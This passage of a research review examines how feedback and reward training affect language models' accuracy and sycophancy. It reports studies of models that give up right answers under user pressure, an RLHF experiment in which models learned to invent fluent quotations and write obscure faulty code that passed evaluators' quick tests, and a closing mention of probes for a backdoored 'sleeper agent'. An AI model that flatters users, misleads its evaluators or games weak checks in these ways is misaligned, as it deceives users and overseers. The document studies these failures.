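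The researchers' own comparison shows that the risk is real. They tested several methods on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and used a different model for the final scoring. The results for biographies are below, and the last column is an average over the biographies.

| Training | True claims | False claims | Share of claims true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 17.6 | 12.5 | 49% |
| Factuality tuning with DPO | 18.1 | 12.3 | 51% |
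| Factuality tuning with SFT | 5.7 | 4.0 | 54% |
| Reward for each claim | 17.3 | 11.0 | 56% |

The SFT version of factuality tuning improved its score but gave a third as much information. Rewarding claims individually kept nearly all the true ones and removed about one false claim in eight, although the model answered slightly fewer prompts (79%, down from 84%). Averaged over biographies and two sets of questions, the share of true claims rose from 64% to 69% with this method and to about 65% with either form of factuality tuning. The gains are modest, but the starting model was already a finished assistant.

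Tamo and colleagues obtained larger gains in 2026 in a narrower setting. Their models read intensive-care records and listed the patient's likely heart conditions, with reasons. The reward had three parts: a readable format, a match with the recorded diagnoses, and reasoning supported by the record, which counted double. A separate language model, trained to detect support and contradiction, scored the reasoning. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, a score that penalizes both wrong and missed diagnoses rose from 37.0 to 54.5. The share of its diagnoses that were both right and supported by the record rose from 32% to 62%.

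SFT on selected examples took the same model to 49.1 and 41%, so it produced most of the gain in accuracy, while the reward produced most of the gain in support. The gain in support is less surprising than the gain in accuracy, because the reward and the final test measured support in the same way. A different judge marked the diagnoses in the final test, so the gain in accuracy is harder to explain as reward hacking.

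### Why a right-or-wrong reward discourages "I don't know"

Checking facts doesn't remove every incentive to bluff. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being right if it guesses, and the reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. Guessing gets an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8, while "I don't know" always gets −1. Guessing would still get a higher average reward if the chance of being right were one in a thousand.

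*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. A guess with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, so guessing earns more than declining only if p is above 50%.

| Chance that a guess is right | Average reward for guessing | "I don't know" under right-or-wrong reward | "I don't know" under three-way reward |
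|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.8 | −1 | 0 |
| 40% | −0.2 | −1 | 0 |
| 70% | +0.4 | −1 | 0 |

In training, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If a group has one wrong answer and one that declines, both get −1 under the right-or-wrong reward, so the model learns nothing from the question. Under the three-way reward the average is −0.5, so declining becomes more likely and the wrong answer less likely. If a group instead has two right answers, one wrong one and one that declines, the three-way average is 0.25, and declining falls slightly below it. The three-way reward therefore makes the model more likely to decline questions it never gets right and to answer those it often does.

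Wei and colleagues trained models, including Llama 3.1 8B, on questions from the CRAG benchmark and gave them retrieved documents to read.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| SFT on correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0.0% |
| RLHF | 52.7% | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

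The right-or-wrong reward produced the most right answers and almost eliminated "I don't know". The three-way reward produced about 4 percentage points fewer right answers and 20 points fewer wrong ones. When the model did answer, it was right 74% of the time under the three-way reward and 60% of the time under the right-or-wrong reward.

The difference was larger on hard questions that almost no method got right. The model with the right-or-wrong reward answered nearly all of these wrong, while the one with the three-way reward declined to answer 84.5% of the time. When the models had no documents to consult, training on right-or-wrong rewards made errors more common. Because Llama stopped declining to answer, its wrong answers rose from 53% to 63%, averaged over four benchmarks. Its right answers also rose, from 32% to 37%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen an improvement.

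The right reward for declining to answer depends on how much risk of error is acceptable. If "I don't know" earns a reward of a, the model should guess when its chance of being right, p, is above (1 + a) ÷ 2. That threshold is 25% for a reward of −0.5 and 75% for +0.5. Wei and colleagues tested rewards of −0.5, zero and +0.5. As the reward rose, wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% and then 15.8%, while right answers fell from 57.7% to 56.6% and then 50.5%. They judged zero the best setting, using a score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. That score also counts declining as zero, so it was likely to favour a reward of zero. In medicine, a higher threshold might well be worth the loss of some right answers.

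### Approval compared with checking

Wei and colleagues' experiment also allows a fairly direct comparison between RLHF and rewards based on known answers, because both used the same starting models and the same questions. When the models had documents to read, RLHF raised the average share of right answers across the four benchmarks from 38% to 43% for Llama and from 39% to 42% for Qwen 2.5, another open model. Rewards based on known answers raised it to 52% for Llama and 48% for Qwen 2.5.

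Without documents, RLHF sharply reduced Llama's accuracy, from 32% to 21%, and barely changed Qwen's, from 23% to 22%. The right-or-wrong reward raised Llama's accuracy to 37% and Qwen's to 29%. These results come from one RLHF recipe on two fairly small models, and much of Llama's loss came on benchmarks other than the one used for training. Still, the pattern makes sense if preference training mainly helps a model choose well among answers it can already find. Accuracy also rose in a corrected rerun of Wen, Zhong and colleagues' experiment on questions about long passages, which a later section covers.

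Tamo and colleagues similarly report that earlier research by Tian and colleagues got better results from preference pairs based on checked claims than from rewards based on human labels. Tamo and colleagues argue that human feedback often rewards plausible claims over verifiable ones.

The most impressive gains in accuracy therefore don't come from feedback training in the sense used here, since nobody's approval entered the reward. They still support part of the argument, because they show that optimisation improves accuracy when the judge is accurate, as Shapira and colleagues' theory predicts. Human approval can also improve accuracy to the extent that raters can tell right from wrong, and the modest gains of InstructGPT and of RLHF with documents suggest that they often can. Raters who have the source and time to read it are much closer to fact-checkers than hurried raters who see only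 the answer.

Automatic checks also need known answers or reference material. TruthRL used questions with short known answers, factuality tuning used prompts about people and subjects with Wikipedia pages, and EvidenceRL used diagnoses already on record. Among the requests that Ouyang and colleagues collected from OpenAI's customers, only about 18% were classification or question answering, while about 57% were open-ended writing or brainstorming. Most writing and brainstorming requests have no answer key, so developers still depend on preferences for them.

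## The case that the fault lies mainly in earlier training

Both of the preceding cases assume that the preference stage changes a model a good deal, for worse or for better. Yang and colleagues question that assumption. If a model already flatters its users and gives way to them at the end of SFT, the habit can't have started in the preference stage. Finding out requires testing the same model after each stage of training, which is possible only when developers release the intermediate versions, called checkpoints. Developers have done this for a handful of open models, and in 2026 several groups tested these checkpoints and reached conflicting conclusions. They all measured sycophancy, but none measured whether a model's wrong answers convince people, so their results bear only indirectly on the wider claim.

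### Three benchmarks at every stage

Yang and colleagues tested Olmo 3 (7 billion parameters), Tülu 3 (8 billion, built on Meta's Llama 3.1) and SmolLM3 (3 billion) on three benchmarks:

- SycEval asks maths and medical questions and counts how often a model swaps a right answer for a wrong one that the user insists on, sometimes with an invented research paper as support.
- A benchmark by Perez and colleagues gives the model a user's biography and opinions, then asks which of two positions it supports. A model that ignored the user would agree about 50% of the time.
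- ELEPHANT asks for personal advice and scores, among other things, how often the model validates the user's feelings or avoids direct guidance.

The table shows the four cases where the preference stage raised the score, followed by two of the other five. All figures are percentages, and higher figures mean more sycophancy.

| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference stage | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
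| Gives up right answers | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Agrees with opinions | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Agrees with opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Flatters in advice | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Gives up right answers | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agrees with opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |

In all nine combinations of model and test, the SFT checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the checkpoint after the preference stage. Where the preference stage raised the score, the average increase was 4.2 percentage points. On the advice test, earlier training raised scores by 27 to 35 points between the base model and the end of SFT.

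The 92% figure slightly understates the preference stage's contribution, because only agreement above 50% indicates sycophancy on the opinion test. Measured from that baseline, Tülu 3 had 83% of its later sycophancy before the preference stage. SmolLM3 was already at 91.8% after SFT, which left the preference stage little room to add anything.

Averages also hide large changes in opposite directions. One part of the advice test uses posts by people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong. After the preference stage, the share of Olmo 3's replies that validated these people rose from 74.0% to 87.6%, and the share that were evasive rose from 65.8% to 83.9%, but the share that accepted their account of the situation fell from 87.7% to 70.5%. The score in the table leaves out the changes in evasiveness and in acceptance of the person's account.

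The largest late increase in the table came after the preference stage, when Olmo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points during the final stage of training. Yang and colleagues describe that stage as reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. But Ettinger and colleagues, who trained Olmo 3, also applied reinforcement learning to open-ended conversation, where another language model scored the responses. If those scores caused the increase, it came from a form of feedback training. Yang and colleagues tested the model only before and after the whole stage, so their results can't show which reward was responsible.

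The base models' high scores on the first test are also weak evidence. Base models don't hold conversations, so Yang and colleagues gave them a transcript with the question, the model's answer and the user's rebuttal, followed by the label "Revised Answer:". A program that continues text would probably write a different answer after that label, regardless of the rebuttal.

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that separates agreeing with a user's opinion from disagreeing, and measured how strongly samples of the training data activated it. SFT and preference data scored about the same per example in two of the three models, and preference data scored somewhat higher in Olmo 3. But SFT had 7 to 43 times as many examples, and each model's four highest-scoring datasets came from SFT.

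In preference training, the contrast between the two responses in a pair matters more than either response alone, so volume is a poor guide here. That contrast can point towards sycophancy even if neither response looks sycophantic, and in all three models the preferred responses scored higher for sycophancy than the rejected ones.

### How firmly a model holds an answer, and how far a claim pushes it

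A model that changes its answer less often than before isn't necessarily less influenced by its user. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate two quantities that determine whether an answer changes. They gave models multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and read the probability of each option just before the model answered. Then

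firmness = log P(model's own answer) − log P(suggested answer), without the claim

push = firmness − the same difference with the claim present

The suggested answer can win only if the push is at least as large as the firmness.

Suppose a base model's right answer leads a wrong one by 2 on this scale, or odds of about 7 to 1. A claim with a push of 3 changes the lead to −1, so the model switches to the wrong answer. After further training, the lead is 8 and the same claim has a push of 6, which leaves the right answer ahead by 2. Anyone who counted changed answers would conclude that the training had made the model more resistant, even though the claim now moves it twice as far.

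Yao and colleagues measured firmness and accuracy in 13 checkpoints with 7 or 8 billion parameters, drawn from five model lineages (each a base model and the versions trained from it). Training after the base stage made the models two to twenty times as firm, depending on the lineage and the set of questions. Accuracy rose much less, by a few points on three of the four question sets and by up to 17 on TruthfulQA. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the released models typically gave their chosen answer a probability between 0.89 and 1.0, although they were right only 57–71% of the time. Firmness of this kind makes a model less likely to abandon a right answer after a bad suggestion, but also less likely to accept correction of a wrong one.

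A claim in the prompt already swayed every base model, and the effect depended on who made the claim. A statement from a professor moved the models further than one from a stranger described as almost always wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons between sources in each lineage on each of four sets of questions, and the difference went in the same direction in the base and released models in 196 of 200 cases. In most lineages, later training widened the differences between sources but kept their general order.

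It is debatable whether this is sycophancy. Giving more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger is sensible, and part of the effect isn't deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" endorses nothing, yet it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement. In base models, the user's opinion or the professor's added only about one unit to that. Base models tend to treat claims in a text as evidence about how the text continues, as one would expect from training to predict text.

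A larger comparison also found that later training mainly makes a model's right answers harder to overturn, without clearly making the model harder to influence. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) matched base models with released versions of the same size and gave them questions with one right and one tempting wrong option. Under pressure, the released models gave up 16.3% of their right answers, compared with 23.3% for the base models. Their typical lead for the right answer over the wrong one was 10.75 units larger. Pressure also shifted that lead by 2.67 units more in the released models, but the difference was not reliable when the shift was measured relative to the range of each model's own leads.

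### Giving way when the user objects

The pattern reverses when the user objects after the model has answered. Yao and colleagues sent the message "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" and sorted each model's right answers into five equal groups by firmness. The base models mostly kept their answers, giving up no more than 20% in any group except Qwen 2.5's two least firm groups. This test leaves out Olmo 2's base model because it stopped replying with a letter. The released models gave up more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest ones. At equal firmness, every later checkpoint gave up its answers more often than its base model.

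More than one training stage can strengthen this habit. In the Tülu 3 lineage, it was strongest after SFT and DPO weakened it, which supports Yang and colleagues. In the Olmo 2 lineage, it grew through SFT, DPO and the final stage, so a preference stage can also make the problem worse.

An objection changes a model's answer much more often when it names another answer. When the user replied "I think the answer is B" after the model had answered, the later checkpoints switched to the suggested option on 61–100% of the questions they had got right. The same sentence placed before the question changed only 12–52%. Holding an answer firmly did little to prevent a switch in conversation. Olmo 2 gave up every one of its firmest answers at every stage after the base model. The released version of Qwen 2.5 was the exception, giving up only about a quarter of its firmest answers, so training an assistant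 doesn't have to produce this behaviour.

Yao and colleagues conclude that "sycophancy" covers two behaviours with different origins. Deferring to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining, while giving up a stated answer comes from later stages of training. This explains much of the disagreement in earlier research, because some researchers tested the first behaviour and others the second.

### Why the stage studies disagree

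Pretraining doesn't account for all of the sycophancy. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put misleading cues in prompts and found that four of five base models almost never followed them. In Llama 3.1, the cues overturned 11 right answers in the base model and about 5,950 in the released one. These counts exaggerate the contrast because they don't adjust for how many questions each model could answer without the cue. But the adjusted rate for Olmo 2 still rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT.

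Yao and colleagues tested four of the same five model families and found the opposite when the prompt contained a claim. Base models changed their answers more often than released ones. The results differ partly because only one of the seven kinds of cue that Gupta and colleagues used was a user suggesting an answer. Others included worked examples with wrong answers and a fake earlier answer by the assistant. A model could become more sensitive to these simply by learning to use everything in a conversation.

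The user's suggestion was also the only cue that left a clear trace in the base models' internal activations. From those activations, Gupta and colleagues could partly predict which suggestions would later sway the released model. This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that base models register such claims, but it doesn't explain why the base models acted on them so much less in one experiment than in the other. The prompts differed in wording and layout, and neither group tested the other's.

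In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion) abandoned 40.7% and 51.7% of their right answers when asked "are you sure?" Yao and colleagues cite these results as evidence about base models, which would contradict both groups, but this seems to be a misreading. Genadi and colleagues apparently use "base" for a model without their intervention on its activations, and the sample replies ("You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies") read like those of a finished assistant. If the models were finished assistants, the figures match what others found in released models and don't show which training stage is responsible.

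Results for Olmo 3 also conflict. Blank, Ying and colleagues report in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that the model gave up 12% of its right answers after SFT and 32% after DPO. On Yang and colleagues' most similar test, the rate rose only from 60.5% to 63.8%. The two tests applied different pressure. Blank and colleagues used eleven objections that named no other answer, while Yang and colleagues always named a wrong one. Yang and colleagues also delivered half of their rebuttals before the question, so their score mixes the two behaviours that Yao and colleagues separate. When Blank and colleagues tried objections that named a wrong answer, every model they tested gave way more often. Under pressure that strong, the SFT checkpoint may already give way on most of the questions where the later checkpoint does.

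Huang and Cai (2026) tested by far the most checkpoints, 741 from 30 lineages, in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*. They used moral questions, such as whether it was acceptable to put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, had the user disagree, and measured how much more often the model reversed the verdict than it did after a neutral remark.

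In most lineages this behaviour was present before any assistant training, including in conversation, where Yao and colleagues found little of it. The number of options may explain why their result differs. With only two possible verdicts, "I don't think your answer is right" amounts to naming the other one, and their base models also gave way more on a set of two-option questions. A model may also be more willing to drop a verdict that someone else wrote for it.

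Huang and Cai's results also show that the "earlier training" at fault can include examples of instructions and responses, not just ordinary web text. In Olmo 3, the user's disagreement raised the rate of reversals by 24 percentage points at the end of the first part of pretraining. The effect grew to 59 points within 2,000 steps of mid-training, a later part of pretraining in which the developers had added such examples. In Apertus, another open model, the effect stayed low until SFT and then rose from 10 to 27 points. Across lineages, the effect typically changed by 11 points, in either direction, between the base model and the released model.

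But later training largely determined which questions a model gave way on. Huang and Cai tried to predict these questions for six released models from other checkpoints, using a scale on which 0 means that a checkpoint's response to pressure adds no useful information and 1 means a perfect prediction. When the user stated an opposing opinion, each model's own DPO checkpoint scored between 0.85 and 0.98. The base model scored no more than 0.15, and the best model trained from the same base by another route reached 0.44. So even when a preference stage barely changes the average, as in many of Yang and colleagues' comparisons, the model may have started giving way on some questions and stopped on others.

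### A rise that nobody's approval caused

Blank and colleagues went beyond comparing checkpoints and changed the preference data to find out what caused the rise in Olmo 3. Half of its preference pairs came from a simple recipe in which a strong model, Qwen3 32B, wrote every preferred response and a weak one, Qwen3 0.6B, wrote every rejected response. The reward that best fits such data is

log(probability of the response under the strong model ÷ its probability under the weak model)

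DPO then moves the trained model towards whatever distinguishes the strong model from the weak one. Much of that difference is skill, but the strong model also gave way to objections 22.5 times as often as the weak one, and the trained model picked up this tendency.

The best evidence comes from swapping the labels. Olmo 3 initially gave up 12% of its right answers. This rose to 35% after training on the strong-versus-weak pairs alone, but fell to 0.6% when the weak model's responses were marked as preferred. Blank and colleagues also trained 15 versions on responses from different pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates of giving way accounted for 76% of the variation in the results. SFT on the preferred responses alone produced less than half of the rise, so the contrast between preferred and rejected responses mattered more than the preferred responses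 did.

The same recipe worked on Tülu 3. Its original preference data, in which GPT judged responses from many models, had slightly lowered the rate at which the model gave way. When Blank and colleagues replaced those responses with ones from the strong and weak Qwen models, the rate more than doubled. The effect of a preference stage on sycophancy can therefore depend on which models wrote the responses, so an average over three released models is weak evidence about preference training in general.

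The pairs contained almost no open sycophancy, with about 6% of both preferred and rejected responses agreeing with a view the user had expressed. Where only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, that response was preferred only 10.6% of the time. Under Shapira and colleagues' amplification theory, a reward learned from these choices should have favoured correcting the user. Sycophancy rose anyway, for a reason other than a preference for agreement. This is evidence against Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the preference stage plays a minor part, at least for Olmo 3, but it doesn't support the idea that raters' approval caused the rise.

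### Whether small models are enough

Yang and colleagues' models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the experiments by Blank and colleagues and by Gupta and colleagues used models of similar size. Some of the findings hold for larger models. Yao and colleagues repeated their measurements of firmness and push on models with up to 72 billion parameters. Larger base models were only a little firmer than smaller ones, and a base Llama with 70 billion parameters was less firm than a released Llama with 8 billion. Claims in the prompt pushed the larger models about as hard as the smaller ones. However, these measurements didn't cover objections in conversation, where later training seems to do the most damage.

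De Marez and colleagues found that the released version resisted pressure better than its base model in 17 of 23 matched pairs, and that five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. This is a reason for caution about the smallest models, because the effect of later training can change direction with size. SmolLM3, one of Yang and colleagues' three models, is in the size range where the effect is least predictable. None of these experiments covers the training of a leading commercial model, which may involve many more rounds of feedback. Most of them also required a single letter, word or verdict, so the model had no room to reason before answering.

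### Judges that are models

Human raters didn't choose between the responses for either Tülu 3 or Olmo 3, which is a more serious problem for any conclusion about human approval. Yang and colleagues introduce preference alignment as training on pairs that people have annotated, and they suggest that human preferences may be less responsible for sycophancy than developers' choices of data. Their results for these two models can't support that comparison, because the stage they tested didn't use human preferences. A preference stage that rarely rewards agreement with false beliefs may well add little sycophancy, but one built on the choices of hurried or flattered people might add more.

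Human approval may also have influenced the models before the preference stage, through the models that wrote much of the SFT data. As a first check, Yang and colleagues measured a collection of human preference data against their sycophancy direction, and it scored lower than the models' SFT and preference data. That score reflects how the text in the collection reads, but they didn't train a model on the choices people made.

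Earlier assistants can shape even a model's pretraining data. Qwen 2.5 was the only base model that readily followed Gupta and colleagues' cues, and its developers had used earlier Qwen assistants to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest this as a possible cause, but they couldn't test it.

SFT can also pass on raters' approval directly when it uses responses that people preferred, as in Li and colleagues' experiment, so a habit that appeared during SFT could still have come from raters' choices. To separate these influences, researchers would need to start from a base model with no assistant-written text in its training data and give it SFT on responses that people wrote. They would then train copies of that model on the same pairs of responses, with people choosing the better response for some copies and models choosing it for others.

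## The experiment with time-limited human evaluators

Wen and colleagues directly tested whether RLHF makes people more likely to believe a model's wrong answers. They asked people to judge answers the model gave before and after RLHF, without telling them which version had written each one, and compared the judgements with answers known to be right.

Wen and colleagues were looking for an effect that nobody had aimed for, which they call "U-Sophistry" (the U stands for "unintended"). They point out that in earlier research on misleading models, someone had told the model to deceive people, trained it on malicious examples, or given it a reward designed to be gamed. They meant to use only methods that a developer might choose in good faith.

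### Two tasks with known answers

The reading task uses multiple-choice questions about long passages, mostly science-fiction stories and magazine articles. For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) paid people to read each passage in full and write questions about it, and other readers with no time limit determined the correct answers. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words. When three new readers took their time and voted, they matched the official answer on 93.5% of questions. On half the questions, most of the five people who had only 45 seconds each answered incorrectly.

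Wen and colleagues cut the four options to two, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose one and write an argument for it, and it could quote the passage.

The programming task comes from APPS, a benchmark of competition-style problems. The problems have an average of 34 unit tests each, which run a program on a given input and compare its output with the expected one. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

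Both starting models had about 7 billion parameters. The reading model was Llama 2 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 531 sample answers with arguments. The programming model was DeepSeek Coder after SFT on 2,148 reference solutions. Wen and colleagues then trained each with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

### Three rewards

They trained the reading model twice, with different reward models. The task-specific reward model was trained on judgements that Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had collected for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The judges read arguments about stories from the same dataset and decided which answer was right. They had no time limit, but they saw only the arguments and any quotations, not the story itself. Software marked quotations as verified if they matched the text.

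The general reward model was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type any prompt, see two models' responses and vote for the better one. Developers often use these votes to rank and advertise their models.

No comparable collection of human judgements existed for programs, so Wen and colleagues simulated a human rater. In a pilot study, their evaluators usually checked a program by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average. The researchers therefore set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two simplest of the problem's tests and 0 otherwise. A test counted as simple if many of the starting model's programs passed it. They later found a correlation of 0.59 between this reward and the evaluators' real judgements. The correlation between two human evaluators was 0.63, and the correlation between true correctness and the evaluators' judgements was 0.49.

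The programming model's reward thus came from an automatic check, never from human ratings. The check was made weak enough to approximate a hurried human evaluator. The result on this task shows what can happen when a reward misses the same errors people miss, but the training didn't include the step in which a reward model learns from people.

### The evaluators

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired native English speakers through Upwork, a freelancing site. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students. After a trial round, the researchers kept 35 of 45 people, removing those with very low accuracy, particularly anyone who simply agreed with the model. For the programming task, they recruited 20 computer science or electronic engineering students, all experienced in Python, and kept 10 after removing those who were careless or appeared to be pasting in ChatGPT's verdicts.

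Evaluators on the reading task saw the passage, the question, both options and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide. The programmers who evaluated code had ten minutes and could run the program on tests they wrote themselves. No evaluator saw the same question twice.

Evaluators chose one of five levels of confidence that the output was correct, from 0% to 100%. A choice of 75% or 100% counted as approval. "Unsure" counted as disapproval, so being unsure about a correct answer counted as an error.

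For each comparison, Wen and colleagues drew 250 questions. The models before and after training were both right on 100 of these and both wrong on another 100. Only one was right on the remaining 50. Wen and colleagues weighted the judgements to match how often each case occurs in the full set of questions.

### Results

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
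| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| False positive rate before | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False positive rate after | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The increases given in the paper with a percent sign are percentage points. For example, the false positive rate on the reading task with the task-specific reward rose by 24.1 points, a 59% increase over the starting rate.

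The changes in approval and error rates also show whether evaluators accepted more wrong outputs or more right ones. Accepting one more wrong output raises both rates, while accepting one more right output raises approval and lowers error. If correctness stayed the same, the increase in wrong outputs accepted is half the sum of the two changes, and the increase in right outputs accepted is half the difference.

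| Change per 100 outputs | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted | +10.8 | +8.4 | +14.4 |
| Right outputs accepted | −4.8 | +1.0 | about 0 |

So nearly all of the extra approval went to wrong outputs. With the task-specific reward, evaluators also became less willing to accept right answers, which can't be seen from the headline rise of 6.0 points. These evaluators were wrong on 58.5% of answers, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

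On the reading task, restricting the false positive rate to questions that the model got wrong both before and after training isolates the effect of its arguments. Each question has only two options, so the model chose the same wrong option both times and only its argument for that option changed. The programming figure is harder to interpret because two wrong programs can differ in how wrong they are. Evaluators may have accepted some of the trained model's programs more often because those programs were closer to working.

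These rates come from fairly small samples. If each output received one judgement, chance alone would typically shift the difference between two approval rates by four or five points, so the rise of 6.0 points is weak evidence by itself. For the false positive rate, with about 100 questions in each setting, chance would typically shift the difference by about seven points, well below the observed rises of 18 to 24 points.

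The reading model was also poor at the task. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that, with the general reward, it got about 52% of questions right before training and 50% after. Guessing would get 50%, so the model had little except its argument to win approval with. They also found that the training had used truncated passages, and they could not reproduce the effect after fixing this and other problems.

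### How confident the evaluators were

After the model's feedback training, evaluators on the reading task more often accepted wrong answers with 100% confidence. Programmers more often accepted wrong programs with 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program bug-free.

Wen and colleagues advise caution about these ratings because of how they paid people. A programmer who gave a verdict with full confidence earned $9 if it was correct and $1 if it was incorrect. A verdict given at 75% confidence earned $4 if correct and $2 if incorrect, and "unsure" earned $2. Someone with no idea whether a program worked would therefore earn $5 on average by guessing with full confidence, $3 by guessing at 75% and $2 by answering "unsure". The scheme rewarded correct verdicts, as intended, but it also paid people to overstate their confidence. It applied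 equally to both versions of the model, so it doesn't explain why evaluators accepted more wrong programs after training.

### Better arguments for wrong answers

Wen and colleagues read the evaluators' comments to find out what had convinced them. On the reading task, both the starting model and the trained model invented quotations, but the trained model's were more believable. One question asked why a doctor could examine Parks, an alien on Earth, without becoming suspicious. The right answer was that Parks's species has almost the same anatomy as humans. Both models answered that Parks had a very good disguise, and invented a quotation in which the doctor called him a fine specimen of a human being. The starting model's quotation trailed off into "You're a human being at all", and the evaluator rejected the answer. The trained model's quotation was fluent, and the evaluator accepted it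 as direct evidence.

In another case, about the effects of making academic journals free to read, the starting model gave a vague argument for the wrong option. The trained model backed the same option with quotations full of figures on the benefits to the British and Australian economies. The figures had little to do with the question, which was about where publishers' funds would go, but the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

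The trained model also picked out real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even an evaluator who looked them up. Before training, the model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, and evaluators noticed. After training, it more often defended the same option throughout, and its logical errors were harder to find.

Good arguments for right answers are also fluent, specific and consistent, so these habits are not bad in themselves. But evaluators had been treating clumsiness as a sign of error, and training removed much of the clumsiness without removing the errors.

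### Programs that pass the evaluator's tests

Before training, the model's faulty programs typically failed the first test that an evaluator wrote. After training, its faulty programs could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. Some improvement on simple tests was to be expected, because the reward had favoured programs that passed two such tests. But the improvement carried over to the evaluators' tests, which had not been used in training.

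The trained model's faulty programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (short, named pieces of code for one job each) and higher cyclomatic complexity, a measure of the number of separate paths through a program. One problem gave a list of numbers, each 1 or −1, and asked whether the list could be rearranged to make a given stretch of it add up to zero. The starting model put this test in a small function called "check", where an evaluator could easily see the mistake. The trained model wrote nested loops with no helper function. The evaluator gave up on following the logic and relied on tests, and the program passed them all. On the benchmark's full set of tests, the trained model's program passed 26.8%, while the starting model's more readable program passed 58.3%.

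Evaluators often began by looking for code that would crash on unusual inputs, for example by reading past the end of a list. The trained model made fewer mistakes of that kind, so more of its faulty programs passed this check and evaluators had to catch them through testing.

Wen and colleagues give full test results for four pairs of faulty programs. In two pairs, the trained model's program passed fewer tests than the starting model's, so evaluators found worse code more convincing. In the other two it passed more, 44.7% against 34.2% in one case. Those programs were still wrong, but they were somewhat better as well as more convincing. Four selected examples can't show which result is more common. The average share of tests passed would have helped to show whether the trained model's code was generally better or worse.

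### Other explanations

To check whether a few gullible evaluators had produced the whole effect, Wen and colleagues compared each person's error rate on the two versions of the model. In the reading task, it rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward and 76% with the general reward. In programming, it rose for 90%. The average increase was statistically significant in both reading settings (p = 0.003 for each), but only barely in programming (p = 0.049), which had just ten evaluators.

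There is no sign that evaluators tried less hard on the trained model's work. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, with more variety.

A third possibility is that any reinforcement learning on these tasks would have made wrong outputs more convincing. To test this, Wen and colleagues repeated the training but rewarded the reading model only for choosing the right option and the programming model only for passing every test. People then judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions. This time correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the original rewards.

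This control is good evidence that the choice of reward matters, and that the training method could improve correctness when correctness was rewarded. It is weaker evidence of how a better reward would affect readers. On the reading task, the new reward didn't depend on the argument, and the resulting arguments were so unconvincing that evaluators often chose "unsure". They accepted fewer wrong answers partly because the model had no incentive to explain any answer well. This problem doesn't arise in programming, where the program is the whole output, and evaluators there became more confident and better calibrated.

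### Looking for the errors inside the model

A probe that reads the model's internal activations might detect wrong outputs that people miss. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2024 that such a probe worked strikingly well on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code whenever a certain trigger appeared. They built the probe from a single pair of examples, in which an assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is a helpful AI. The difference between the activations for the two answers gives a direction, and the probe measures how far the activations for a new program lie along it.

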